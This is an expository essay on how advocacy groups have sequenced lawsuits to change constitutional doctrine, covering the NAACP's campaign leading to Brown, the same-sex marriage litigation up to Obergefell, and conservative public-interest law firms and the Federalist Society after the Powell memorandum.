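In the 1930s, a Black family that sued for a place in a white Southern school was a one-shotter in Galanter's sense. The lawsuit cost more than most families could afford, white employers might punish the parents for it, and the child might finish school before the case ended. The school board had public money, lawyers, and a favorable precedent. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), a case about railroad cars, the Supreme Court had ruled that states could separate people by race if the separate facilities were equal.

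The NAACP could use one family's lawsuit to prepare for the next. It brought a series of narrow cases over about twenty years, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools were unconstitutional.

### The Garland Fund and the Margold report

The campaign's first large grant came from the Garland Fund. As Witt (2022) recounts in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million in 1920. Roger Baldwin, founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a fund for labor movements and the protection of minorities. The fund's last big project was a grant to the NAACP for lawsuits against segregation. The directors soon cut the proposed grant from more than $300,000 to $100,000, and after the stock market crash they paid barely $30,000.

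The original idea was to sue for equal spending on Black schools, in the hope that Southern states would find two equal systems too expensive. In 1930 the NAACP hired a lawyer, Nathan Margold, to develop a legal strategy, and he wrote a 218-page report, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *A Call to Secure Equal Educational Opportunities for All*. Margold had already seen that legal rights could have no effect in practice, as *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) notes. He thought officials could let the spending gap reopen after each court order, so the NAACP would have to keep suing, district by district. He proposed challenging segregation itself wherever a state combined it with persistent inequality and gave Black families no effective way to correct that inequality.

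According to *Serving Two Masters* (Bell, 1976), Charles Houston, vice-dean of Howard University's law school, took over the campaign in October 1934. With only a fraction of the promised money, he chose a slower approach, accepting *Plessy* for the time being and suing where a state provided nothing equal for Black students.

Graduate and professional schools suited this plan best. Most Southern states had a law school for white students and none for Black students, so the NAACP did not have to compare buildings or budgets. A state that lost would have to admit the applicant or pay for a new school that few students would attend. White opposition was also likely to be weaker when the students were a few adults instead of thousands of children. Judges also knew from their own experience what a law school gave its students.

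### What each case added

Houston's first important win came in Maryland, where the state university's law school had rejected Donald Murray because he was Black. Houston argued the case with Thurgood Marshall, a former student of his from Baltimore. *Enlisting the Courts in the Civil Rights Fight* recounts that Marshall had wanted to attend the same law school but had not applied because it excluded Black students. In 1935 a judge ordered the university to admit Murray, and Maryland's highest court upheld the order the next year in *Murray v. Pearson*. The court saw no other way to give Murray an equal education because the state had only one law school, but its ruling bound only Maryland's courts.

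Missouri had offered to pay Lloyd Gaines's tuition at a law school in a neighboring state, but the Supreme Court held in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938) that any state that taught law to white students had to offer Black students an equal legal education within its own borders. Missouri responded by opening a separate law school. The NAACP wanted to challenge the school as inferior, but Gaines disappeared. According to Sims's (1989) review of Mark Tushnet's *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, the NAACP's staff had feared from the start that he was not a suitable plaintiff.

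The NAACP also sued over teachers' pay, where the inequality was easy to prove because school boards published separate salary scales. In Norfolk, Virginia, the school board paid Melvin Alston, a Black teacher, $921 a year and white men in comparable jobs $1,200. A federal appeals court ruled in 1940 that such racial pay scales were unconstitutional. A win could help every Black teacher in a district, but school boards found they could keep much of the gap by switching to "merit" ratings.

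Around this time the NAACP created the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, usually called LDF, as a separate corporation. Bell and Sims date it to 1939, while the Legal Defense Fund's *85th Anniversary Impact Report* gives 1940. Gifts to LDF were tax-deductible because, unlike the NAACP, it did not lobby. Marshall directed LDF, which operated as a subsidiary of the NAACP until 1957. After that the two organizations had separate legal staffs and sometimes disagreed about which cases to bring.

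According to Smithsonian Magazine, Marshall told NAACP delegates in Oklahoma in November 1945 that he would get a Black student into the state's main university, and called it the easiest case ever to come before the state's courts. The state courts ruled against his client, Ada Sipuel. In January 1948 the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma had to offer her a legal education as soon as it offered one to white applicants. Within weeks the state set up a law school for her in rooms at the state capitol. The justices declined to intervene again because Sipuel's original case had not raised the issue of whether a separate law school could be equal.

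*Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) tested whether a separate law school for Black students could be equal. Texas had created one after Heman Sweatt, a mail carrier, applied to the University of Texas. The new school had 5 full-time professors and 16,500 library books, compared with 16 professors and more than 65,000 books at the university. The Supreme Court could have relied on those differences alone, but it also considered advantages that nobody could measure, such as the university's reputation and the influence of its graduates. It added that Sweatt would be studying apart from the racial group that included most of the lawyers, judges and jurors he would later deal with. Texas could not give a new school those advantages by spending more money on it.

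On the same day, the Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*. George McLaurin, a doctoral student, had the same teachers and library as his white classmates, but the university made him sit apart from them in class, the library and the cafeteria. The justices held that this separation itself made his education unequal, because it limited his discussions with other students. They did not overrule *Plessy*, but the NAACP could now argue that the same reasoning applied to children.

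### From equal schools to desegregated schools

Until 1950 the NAACP put off deciding whether to seek better Black schools or an end to segregated ones. Tushnet found that Marshall had preferred a direct attack on segregation since 1945 but waited because the issue could have split the organization. In 1950 the NAACP decided to stop supporting suits for separate but equal schools.

This decision changed what local families could ask for. In Prince Edward County, Virginia, Black residents had spent a year trying to get a new high school. According to an account Bell cites, two NAACP lawyers told the residents that they could help only with a suit to abolish segregation. The families agreed, and their case became one of the five that the Supreme Court decided as *Brown*.

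The others came from Kansas, South Carolina, Delaware and Washington, D.C. Bell quotes the lawyer Loren Miller, who thought the combination was carefully managed. It included elementary and high schools, states that required segregation, and one state, Kansas, that only permitted it. The geographical range made it harder to claim that the Court was singling out the South. The Washington case brought in the federal government, which the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection does not cover. The Kansas case was especially useful because the trial judges had found the buildings and teachers in Topeka substantially equal, so the justices could not resolve it by ordering better facilities.

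The lawyers also needed to show that segregation harmed children even in equal buildings. The psychologist Kenneth Clark showed a white doll and a brown doll to 16 Black children in the South Carolina district. Ten preferred the white doll, and 11 said the brown one looked bad. Thirty-two social scientists signed a statement for the Supreme Court on the damage segregation caused. The Court held that separating children by race gave them a lasting feeling of inferiority, and cited Clark's work and other studies in a footnote.

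The doll test was weak evidence about schools, because Clark had no comparison group of children from integrated schools. In a larger study that he and Mamie Clark had published in 1947, 71 percent of Black children in integrated Northern schools said the brown doll looked bad, compared with 49 percent in segregated Southern schools. Prejudice may have harmed both groups, but the results do not show that separate schools caused the difference. *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* gave the Court a stronger basis for its decision, because in both cases it had recognized harms that equal facilities could not cure.

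### How much of this was planned?

Tushnet argued from the NAACP's own files that the sequence of cases leading to *Brown* was mostly improvised, though in hindsight it resembles a master plan. The organization wanted to attack white supremacy, but took "targets of opportunity" as they appeared. It brought many early school cases in Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina partly because its lawyers could reach those states easily and Marshall lived in Maryland. Carter (1988), a former NAACP lawyer, reviewed Tushnet's book harshly, but Sims thought the two disagreed less than Carter suggested.

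The NAACP's lawyers improvised, but they could still choose among cases. For example, the NAACP declined to sue for a North Carolina medical school applicant who had scored very poorly on an aptitude test. Bell quotes Jack Greenberg, who succeeded Marshall at LDF, as saying that the lawyers could not control when suitable plaintiffs came forward but could turn down unpromising cases. They could also influence the order of the cases because no other group was willing and able to finance them. Their situation was therefore close to the one in the model by Dutz and colleagues, which has no rival litigators. Later movements, including the campaign for same-sex marriage, often lacked this advantage.

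Funders may have influenced the choice of targets too. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the Garland Fund helps explain why the NAACP turned from fighting racial violence to fighting segregated education. The final grant was too small to pay for a twenty-year campaign, but the hope of a much larger grant could still have changed the NAACP's priorities at the start.

### Virginia's attempt to stop the lawsuits

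After *Brown*, several Southern states tried to stop the NAACP, which had won the case, from bringing more lawsuits. Virginia already banned "runners," people who find clients for lawyers. In 1956 it extended the ban to agents of any organization that paid for a lawsuit in which it was not a party and had no financial stake, which made the NAACP's way of bringing cases a crime there. Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee passed related laws.

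The record in *NAACP v. Button*, a 1963 U.S. Supreme Court case, describes how the NAACP found plaintiffs. A local branch invited one of the NAACP's 15 Virginia staff lawyers to speak to parents about desegregation. The lawyer brought forms that authorized NAACP and LDF lawyers to represent anyone who signed. The NAACP paid the costs, including up to $60 a day for each lawyer, and clients could withdraw at any time. Seven plaintiffs testified that they had not known they were suing anyone, although the Court did not hold the NAACP responsible for that.

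Virginia's highest court held that these practices were illegal, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brennan wrote that litigation was "a form of political expression" for the NAACP, so the First Amendment protected it. Rules against stirring up lawsuits mainly targeted people who did it for private gain, and the NAACP's lawyers earned less than they could in ordinary practice. Brennan also saw no evidence that the NAACP's aims conflicted with those of its clients.

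Justice Harlan suggested in his dissent that a parent who feared that a school board would close its schools might prefer to wait, while the NAACP wanted to press on. Prince Edward County had closed its public schools in 1959 and did not reopen them until 1964. The majority's rule protected organizations regardless of their politics, and conservative legal groups later copied the NAACP's model.

### Bell's argument about clients

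Derrick Bell, who worked on school cases for LDF from 1960 to 1966, argued in *Serving Two Masters* that civil-rights lawyers had come to put integration ahead of the better schools many of their clients wanted. He did not make this criticism of the early campaign, because he thought lawyers and clients had the same goal at that stage.

Bell included his own advice among his examples. In the early 1960s, a group of parents from Leake County, Mississippi, asked him to help reopen a Black elementary school that their community had helped maintain. He told them that LDF and the NAACP no longer tried to make separate schools equal, but could probably help them desegregate the whole system. The parents later agreed to a desegregation suit. Bell had thought this was the best legal advice available, but he acknowledged that the parents had heard only one side.

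The conflict was more open in Atlanta, where the share of Black students had risen from 32 percent in 1952 to 82 percent in 1974. Lawyers for the local NAACP branch accepted limited desegregation of students in return for desegregated staff and several senior posts for Black administrators, including superintendent. Several thousand of the people they represented signed petitions in favor. The national NAACP removed the branch president who had supported the deal, and LDF lawyers appealed on behalf of other local Black residents but eventually lost.

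In Detroit, where more than 70 percent of students were Black, the NAACP wanted every school to be within 15 percentage points of the district average. The judge pointed out that an elementary school that was 56 percent Black would count as a white school under this plan, while one that was 85 percent Black would count as desegregated. He instead adopted a plan that put more emphasis on improving education.

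Bell attributed the lawyers' persistence to their own ideals and to the organizations' middle-class supporters, Black and white, who believed in integration. Families depended on those organizations because they could rarely afford another lawyer. Bell thus identified a drawback of turning one-shotters into a repeat player, which is that the organization gains control over strategy and may pursue a rule its clients no longer want.

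Nathaniel Jones, the NAACP's general counsel, had defended the lawyers' position in 1974, two years before Bell's article. He said that *Brown* was about human rights, not educational results, and that the Constitution forbade state-imposed segregation as an insult, whatever happened to test scores. Black communities were also divided. In Atlanta, a lawyer who followed one group of parents would have disappointed another. Tushnet concluded that the lawyers could not have imposed their decisions on clients, many of whom were strong-willed idealists. But he was writing about the campaign up to 1950, so his evidence does not answer Bell's criticism of the 1970s.

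Later research challenged Bell's doubts about the educational benefits. The economist Rucker Johnson found in 2011 that court-ordered desegregation had raised Black children's educational attainment and adult earnings, and he linked the gains partly to better-funded schools. These findings are a good argument for the lawyers' policy, but they do not settle who should have chosen it.

### What changed in Southern schools

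The NAACP had asked the Supreme Court for a general order to desegregate. In 1955 the justices instead told local federal courts to see that it happened "with all deliberate speed." Most districts waited to be sued and then delayed however they could. The NAACP and LDF had to fight them one at a time, and many plaintiffs graduated before their cases ended.

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg collected figures on Black children in the 11 states of the former Confederacy.

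| School year | Black children attending school with any white children |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Even these figures exaggerate the amount of integration, because one white schoolmate is enough for a child to count.

Rosenberg concluded that courts can rarely produce major social change by themselves. They cannot spend money or send officials to enforce their orders, so they need help from politicians or the public. In the South, that help came from Congress. As Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues explain in *Southern Schools*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in school districts that received federal funds. It also let the Justice Department sue, so families and civil-rights groups no longer had to bring every case. In 1965 Congress greatly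 increased federal funding for schools, which gave districts more to lose by refusing to desegregate. In the fall of 1964, two-thirds of Southern districts with both Black and white students still had no Black students in their white schools. Two years later, nearly all had begun at least token desegregation.

Critics reply that Congress might not have acted without the earlier court victories. The abstract of *Making Civil Rights Law* (Tushnet, 1994) argues that rulings against segregation had to come before the protests and the 1964 Act. One of its examples does not fit, because the Montgomery bus boycott began in December 1955, almost a year before the Supreme Court struck down bus segregation there. The historian Michael Klarman proposed that *Brown* contributed less directly, by strengthening the most extreme segregationists in Southern politics, whose violence against protesters later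 turned Northern opinion in favor of civil-rights laws.

Courts also contributed after 1964. In 1968 the Supreme Court required desegregation plans that worked in practice, and the next year it ordered districts to stop delaying. By 1970–71, about 86 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children, up from 32 percent two years earlier. Federal funding rules and court orders were both in force during that increase, so Rosenberg's figures cannot separate the effects of the two. The figures do show that *Brown* alone changed very little in Southern classrooms for ten years.

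The lawyers' skill may not fully explain why they won *Brown* either. Bell (1980) argued in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* that the decision came when the interests of Black and white Americans briefly coincided, partly because segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad during the Cold War. If Bell was right, the NAACP's earlier precedents gave the justices a legal basis for a decision that many powerful white Americans had their own reasons to want.

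## Holding back early lawsuits: the campaign for same-sex marriage

The lawyers who campaigned for same-sex marriage had much less control over the order of their cases than the NAACP had. Any couple with a lawyer could sue, and if they lost on appeal, the precedent would apply to couples who had wanted to wait. The main national groups therefore spent years trying to talk their allies out of going to court.

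This kind of restraint is fragile. If each of 50 lawyers has only a 5 percent chance of bringing a premature case, the chance that all 50 hold back is about 8 percent.

### Why *Bowers* made the groups cautious

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), gay-rights lawyers asked the Supreme Court to strike down a Georgia law against sodomy, and the Court upheld it. *Before Losing* (NeJaime, 2025) recounts how the defeat had effects well beyond criminal law. The next year, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that if states could criminalize the conduct that defined gay people as a group, a lower court could hardly object to other government discrimination against them. The Supreme Court did not overrule *Bowers* until *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003.

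Four organizations did most of the litigation: Lambda Legal, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the National Center for Lesbian Rights, and Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD), which worked in New England. Leachman's *Fighting Chance* reports that, in response to *Bowers*, they began meeting twice a year to plan together, moved their cases from federal to state courts, and concentrated on parents' rights and on partial recognition for couples, such as domestic partnerships. They turned away couples who wanted to sue for the right to marry. Some accounts attribute this to the poor odds of winning, others to activists who objected to marriage as an institution.

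### The Hawaii case that the groups declined

In December 1990, three same-sex couples applied for marriage licenses in Honolulu. Issenberg, in *On This Day in 1991*, calls the applications little more than a publicity stunt by the activist Bill Woods, who hoped to force the ACLU's Hawaii affiliate to take up the issue. The ACLU and Lambda Legal both refused. Ninia Baehr, one of the applicants, recalled in HuffPost's *Looking Back With Ninia Baehr On The Early Struggle For Same-Sex Marriage* that the national groups expected to lose and feared a backlash.

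Dan Foley, a former legal director of the ACLU of Hawaii, took the case, though he did not expect to win either. He drafted the suit to keep it out of the federal courts, where *Bowers* was the law. In *Baehr v. Lewin* (1993), Hawaii's highest court held that refusing the licenses was sex discrimination and that the state would need a compelling reason to justify it. By then, Lambda Legal and the ACLU of Hawaii had filed briefs for the couples, according to a Lambda Legal timeline (2011). In 1996, a trial judge rejected the state's reasons.

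Opponents had already begun to respond. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act (DOMA), which let states ignore same-sex marriages from other states and, in Section 3, denied federal recognition to all same-sex marriages. According to Lambda Legal's *Baehr v. Miike*, the Act's legislative history named the Hawaiian lawsuit as the reason for the law. Many states passed bans of their own. In 1998, 71 percent of Hawaii's voters approved a constitutional amendment that let the legislature limit marriage to opposite-sex couples, and the following year the state's highest court ended the case without any couple having married. The national groups had foreseen this backlash, though they were wrong about how the court would rule.

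### Choosing the states

Coles (2004), who directed the ACLU's gay-rights project, explained in *Don't Just Sue the Bastards* that the groups were still avoiding the Supreme Court because four justices had already written that the Constitution did not require states to marry same-sex couples. A plaintiff would therefore need the votes of all five remaining justices.

Campaigners could get around this by suing under state constitutions. The U.S. Supreme Court cannot review a ruling that rests only on a state's own constitution, so the justices could not reverse a win there, but the win changed the law in only one state.

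Voters could still undo a court victory by amending the state constitution, as they had in Hawaii and Alaska. The movement lawyers Leachman interviewed therefore looked for states whose constitutions were hard to amend. They also considered how a state chose its judges, how its courts had treated gay parents, and whether they had enough political support to defend a ruling.

GLAD and local lawyers won a partial victory in Vermont, where the state's highest court held in *Baker v. State* (1999) that same-sex couples were entitled to the benefits of marriage. In response, the legislature created civil unions, which provided the state-law benefits but were not called marriages. GLAD then sued in Massachusetts, where two successive legislatures have to approve a constitutional amendment before it goes to voters. In *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), the state's highest court ruled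 that same-sex couples could marry, and opponents never got an amendment onto the ballot.

After *Goodridge*, the groups agreed to win same-sex marriage in favorable states first, then challenge DOMA in federal court, and only then ask the Supreme Court to strike down the remaining state bans. But private lawyers in Arizona and Indiana went against the groups' advice and sued, and they lost. By May 2009, the groups counted four wins and five losses for marriage in state courts over ten years.

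### "Make Change, Not Lawsuits"

In May 2008, California's highest court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. California had no residency requirement, so couples from other states could marry there, go home and sue for recognition. On June 10, a few days before the first weddings, the four legal organizations issued a joint statement called "Make Change, Not Lawsuits". Joe.My.God.'s *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* lists the five other groups that signed it: the Equality Federation, Freedom to Marry, the Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation, the Human Rights Campaign, and the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force.

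The groups encouraged couples to marry if it suited them, to call themselves married, and to ask employers and neighbors to treat them that way. They advised couples not to sue the federal government, their home states or their employers. A revised version, the ACLU's *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* (2009), gives three reasons why losing would leave couples worse off than not suing:

- A state court that had ruled against marriage would later have to overrule itself, which usually takes years.
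- Courts pay attention to one another. The groups thought the defeats in Arizona and Indiana had contributed to narrow losses in New York, Washington and Maryland.
- Opponents could use a ruling that the Constitution allowed discrimination in marriage against gay people in custody, adoption and employment cases.

The groups also noted that the Supreme Court had struck down bans on interracial marriage only after most states had dropped theirs. They wanted more states to allow same-sex marriage before they asked the justices for a national rule.

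This kind of appeal had worked before. The Los Angeles Times article *Gay pairs are urged not to sue* reported that the groups had largely persuaded couples who married in Massachusetts not to sue elsewhere. One couple sued in Florida anyway and lost. But Mathew Staver, an opponent of same-sex marriage, told the newspaper that someone outside the usual groups would soon file a federal suit, and within a year someone did.

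### *Perry* and the federal question

In November 2008, California's voters passed Proposition 8, which amended the state constitution to ban same-sex marriage. A new organization, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, challenged it in federal court the following May in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*. Its lawyers were Ted Olson and David Boies, who had argued against each other in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that decided the 2000 presidential election. They claimed that same-sex couples had a right to marry under the federal Constitution. If the Supreme Court accepted that claim, every state ban would become unenforceable, but if it rejected the claim, the groups would face another harmful precedent like *Bowers*.

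The nine groups publicly opposed the suit. In the ACLU's *Why the Ballot Box and Not the Courts* (2009), they proposed going back to California's voters. They preferred *Gill v. Office of Personnel Management*, a narrower federal case that GLAD had filed in March. It challenged only the federal government's refusal to recognize same-sex marriages from Massachusetts, so a win would not require any state to change its marriage law.

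When private persuasion and public criticism failed, the movement's lawyers tried to join the case as parties, but the judge refused. They then decided to help, because a loss would hurt them whether or not they had approved of the case. They offered contacts with experts and filed supporting briefs. They also tried to limit what the courts would decide. NeJaime explains that they proposed asking only whether California, which already gave same-sex couples the state-law rights of marriage through domestic partnerships, could withhold the word "marriage".

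The trial judge struck down Proposition 8 in 2010. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2012, on narrow grounds close to those the groups had suggested. California's officials had refused to defend the measure, so its sponsors appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the justices held 5–4 that the sponsors had no standing, the personal stake a party needs to bring a case or an appeal. The Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's decision but left the trial judge's order in force. Same-sex couples in California could marry again, but the case set no binding precedent on the right to marry.

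### *Windsor* and the race to *Obergefell*

The Supreme Court struck down Section 3 of DOMA on the same day, in *United States v. Windsor*. Edith Windsor had married Thea Spyer in Canada in 2007, after about forty years together. When Spyer died, the federal government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax, which she would not have owed if married to a man.

These facts made Windsor a good plaintiff. Her loss was easy to measure, New York recognized her marriage, and the justices could rule for her without requiring any state to let same-sex couples marry. Roberta Kaplan, a lawyer at a private firm, represented her together with the ACLU. Leachman found that such partnerships worked best when the firms had long-standing ties with the movement's groups, because those firms deferred to the groups almost as they would to a client.

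*Perry* had pressured the groups to bring their own DOMA cases. One movement lawyer told Leachman that it started "a race to the courthouse", because the worst outcome would be for *Perry* to reach the Supreme Court without a narrower case alongside it. Leachman concludes that *Perry* hurried the groups' first federal challenges to DOMA. That may be true of later cases, but it cannot be true of *Gill*, which GLAD filed more than two months before *Perry*.

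After *Windsor*, the groups stopped urging restraint, and both they and private lawyers challenged state bans across the country. Nobody knew which case would reach the Supreme Court first. In Virginia, Olson and Boies joined one couple's case, and the ACLU and Lambda Legal, which had a separate class action, intervened on appeal. The justices declined to hear that case and several others in October 2014. They took up the question only after the Sixth Circuit upheld bans in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Private lawyers and movement groups shared the work on the combined cases, and in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) the Court ruled 5–4 that every state must let same-sex couples marry.

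### Attempts to overturn *Obergefell*

Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses after *Obergefell* because of her religious beliefs. A couple won damages from her, and she asked the Supreme Court to recognize a religious defense and to overrule *Obergefell*. According to the Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Supreme Court declines Kim Davis case seeking to overturn same-sex marriage ruling* (2025), her petition cited Justice Thomas's 2022 call to reconsider *Obergefell*, which he made when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

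The justices declined to hear her case on November 10, 2025. PBS's *Supreme Court rejects call to overturn decade-old same-sex marriage decision* (2025) reports that she had been trying to avoid paying $360,000 in damages and legal fees. A refusal to hear a case does not decide the legal question, so another party can raise it again.

Opponents are still looking for a chance to overturn *Obergefell*. *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned* (Miller, 2026) calls the decision judicial activism. According to Talking Points Memo's *In SCOTUS Anti-Trans Decision, Christian Right Sees Path to Ending Obergefell*, religious conservatives hoped to build on the Court's June 2026 decision letting states bar transgender girls from girls' sports. *Obergefell* was still in force on its eleventh anniversary that month (The Advocate, *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks*, 2026).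 If the Court overruled it, a 2022 federal law would still require the federal government and every state to recognize valid same-sex marriages, but states could stop issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples.

### Was it right to wait?

Whether advocates should have waited to sue depended on how quickly the odds were improving and how long a defeat would have lasted. Suppose a loss would take 17 years to undo, as *Bowers* did, and waiting five years would raise the chance of winning to 70 percent. The average delay for advocates who wait is then about 10 years. If the chance of winning today is 30 percent, the average delay from suing now is about 12 years, so waiting is better. If the chance is 50 percent, the delay is 8.5 years, so suing now is better. Advocates who disagree only modestly about the current odds can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait.

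The lawyers disagreed about the odds. A private lawyer told Leachman that everyone on one team had expected to win, and doubted that anyone had thought deeply about what a loss would mean. Leachman conducted the interviews in 2016 and 2017, after the campaign had succeeded, so both sides may have remembered their choices as wiser than they were.

There is good evidence that the groups' earlier work mattered. *Windsor* concerned couples who were already legally married, and there would have been few such couples without the victories in individual states. Five states had approved same-sex marriage by May 2009. By the time of *Obergefell*, same-sex couples could marry in 37 states, so the justices were extending a rule that most of the country already had. But federal court rulings accounted for most of the increase, and many of those rulings came in the kind of case the groups had once opposed.

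Olson and Boies could reply that the disaster the groups feared never happened. *Perry* restored same-sex marriage in California without another ballot campaign, which might have failed. In Maine, voters had repealed the state's new marriage law in November 2009, although the groups had expected to be able to defend it. Waiting also harmed couples who were growing old. Windsor was 84 when she won, and Spyer had been dead for four years.

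*Perry* does not show that the Supreme Court was ready in 2013, though, because the justices never decided whether California's ban on same-sex marriage was constitutional. They avoided the question because California's officials had chosen not to appeal, which Olson and Boies could not have counted on when they sued.

Hunter (2017), in *Varieties of Constitutional Experience*, gives most of the credit to the movement's effort to win over undecided voters in ballot campaigns. If that is right, the order of the lawsuits mattered less than either group of lawyers believed. Opinion certainly changed. In Hawaii, 56 percent voted in 2024 to repeal the amendment that 71 percent had approved in 1998.

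### Who decides for a movement?

No court or election had given the nine groups authority over other couples' lawsuits. *Divided We Litigate* (Rubenstein 1997) described how the rules of procedure and legal ethics treat disputes over such authority, and called their model individualist because a lawyer's duty is to the client, not to a shared cause. Bell had worried that civil-rights lawyers put the cause ahead of their clients. The marriage groups had the opposite problem with private lawyers, one of whom told Leachman, "You have a client; you don't have a cause."

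Lawsuits require less agreement than other political methods. As NeJaime (2012) points out in *The Legal Mobilization Dilemma*, a ballot initiative needs signatures and money, while almost any member of a movement can sue. He also argues that success makes defection more likely. The groups' victories had strengthened the legal arguments for marriage and attracted wealthy and influential supporters, which helped make *Perry* possible.

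The groups could refuse to represent a couple or pay for a case, but this prevented a lawsuit only if nobody else would take or fund it. Foley took the Hawaii case after they declined it, and the American Foundation for Equal Rights had its own backers. The groups could ask a judge to let them intervene, but only after someone had sued. Briefs and narrower competing cases could influence what a court decided, but they could not make a plaintiff withdraw.

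Groups that expect others to sue may therefore bring a risky case themselves to keep some control over it. NeJaime sees this pressure behind *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the ACLU and Lambda Legal challenged Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming medical care for minors while lawyers around the country were already bringing similar suits. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban 6–3, and the Eleventh Circuit soon relied on that decision to let a Georgia county exclude transition surgery from its employees' health plan. The same two groups had also challenged Montana's ban under the state constitution, and they won that case in a ruling that the U.S. Supreme Court cannot review.

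## Law firms and networks built to change doctrine after the Powell memorandum

Conservatives studied the methods of the NAACP and other liberal groups and began to copy them in the 1970s. Businesses, foundations and religious groups paid for nonprofit law firms that took cases to advance a cause. They also supported a network of conservative lawyers, professors and judges. Many accounts trace these efforts to a memorandum by Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer. He wrote it in August 1971, less than two months before President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court.

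### What Powell recommended

Powell wrote the memorandum at the request of Eugene Sydnor, who chaired the education committee of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business organization. The Chamber's leaders were to discuss it the next day. *The Powell Memorandum* (Powell, 1971) argued that critics in universities, the press and politics were attacking the American economic system, and that business had barely responded. Most of his proposals were about persuasion. He wanted the Chamber to hire scholars and speakers, review textbooks, monitor television, and urge universities to balance their faculties.

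Powell's memorandum devoted five short paragraphs to the courts. He wrote that the judiciary "may be the most important instrument for social, economic and political change". His models were groups that often opposed business in court, including labor unions, civil-rights groups, the new liberal public-interest law firms, and the ACLU, which started or joined scores of cases a year. He advised the Chamber to hire a skilled legal staff, engage well-known lawyers for Supreme Court briefs, and choose its cases with great care. He did not suggest founding independent law firms, organizing law students or influencing the choice of judges, all of which became central to the conservative movement.

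### The first firms and the Horowitz report

The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973. Its main founder, Ronald Zumbrun, had worked on Governor Ronald Reagan's welfare reforms, and the state's chamber of commerce helped him set it up. In *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"*, Southworth (2005) uses interviews with 72 lawyers from conservative and libertarian groups to describe what followed. By 1978, an umbrella organization had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington.

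The firms were charities, so donations to them were tax-deductible. In return, they were supposed to represent interests that could not pay for their own lawyers. That requirement was hard to reconcile with taking money from businesses and letting donors' interests shape the work. The firms mostly filed amicus briefs in other people's lawsuits, so they could not choose the client, develop the facts or decide whether to settle.

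Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who later worked in the Reagan administration, criticized the firms in a 1980 report for the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor. He predicted that they would achieve little as long as they served businesses that could afford their own lawyers. He called most of the firms' lawyers "appallingly mediocre" and complained that the firms had no ties to leading law schools and were too far from Washington. He told donors to give up control of the firms' agendas and to look for clients other than large corporations. According to Southworth (2025), in *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court*, Horowitz also wanted conservatives to have more say in choosing judges.

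Many of the lawyers Southworth interviewed agreed that the early firms had misunderstood why liberal groups succeeded, although some of these lawyers led groups that competed with those firms for money. Horowitz exempted the Pacific Legal Foundation from much of his criticism. In 1987 the foundation won *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission*, in which the Supreme Court limited the conditions that governments can attach to building permits.

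### The Federalist Society and the later firms

Students at Yale and the University of Chicago started the Federalist Society as a debating group for conservative and libertarian law students. It held its first national conference in 1982. Antonin Scalia, then a professor, advised the Chicago chapter, and the Olin Foundation helped pay for speakers and new chapters.

The Federalist Society does not bring lawsuits, file briefs, lobby or endorse judges, though its members do. *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (Hollis-Brusky, 2015) reports that the Society had more than 40,000 members and affiliates, about a quarter of them students, and that its campus chapters held about 1,000 events a year. Academics made up 37 percent of the speakers at its national meetings between 1982 and 2011, federal judges 13 percent, and executive-branch officials 10 percent. A student could therefore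 meet the people who hire law clerks, fill government jobs and recommend judges. Leonard Leo, one of the Society's leaders, advised Donald Trump on Supreme Court nominees during Trump's first term.

The Society may also influence judges after their appointment. Hollis-Brusky says in Balls & Strikes' *How the Federalist Society Conquered the American Legal System* that judges seek approval from people who matter to them, and that the Society gives conservative judges such an audience.

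In the 1980s, conservative foundations moved money from the regional firms to more specialized groups that brought their own cases. The founders often came from the older firms. Former lawyers from the Washington Legal Foundation started the Center for Individual Rights in 1989, and Clint Bolick and Chip Mellor, who had worked at the Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver, started the Institute for Justice in 1991. The founder of one libertarian group told Southworth that its long-term planning was "patterned after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund very, very consciously".

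The Institute for Justice argues that many licensing laws violate the right to earn a living, and its clients have included hair braiders and small casket makers. The firm challenged state laws that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets, winning in the Sixth Circuit in 2002 and losing in the Tenth Circuit in 2004. It tried again elsewhere and won in the Fifth Circuit in 2013 on behalf of monks at a Louisiana abbey.

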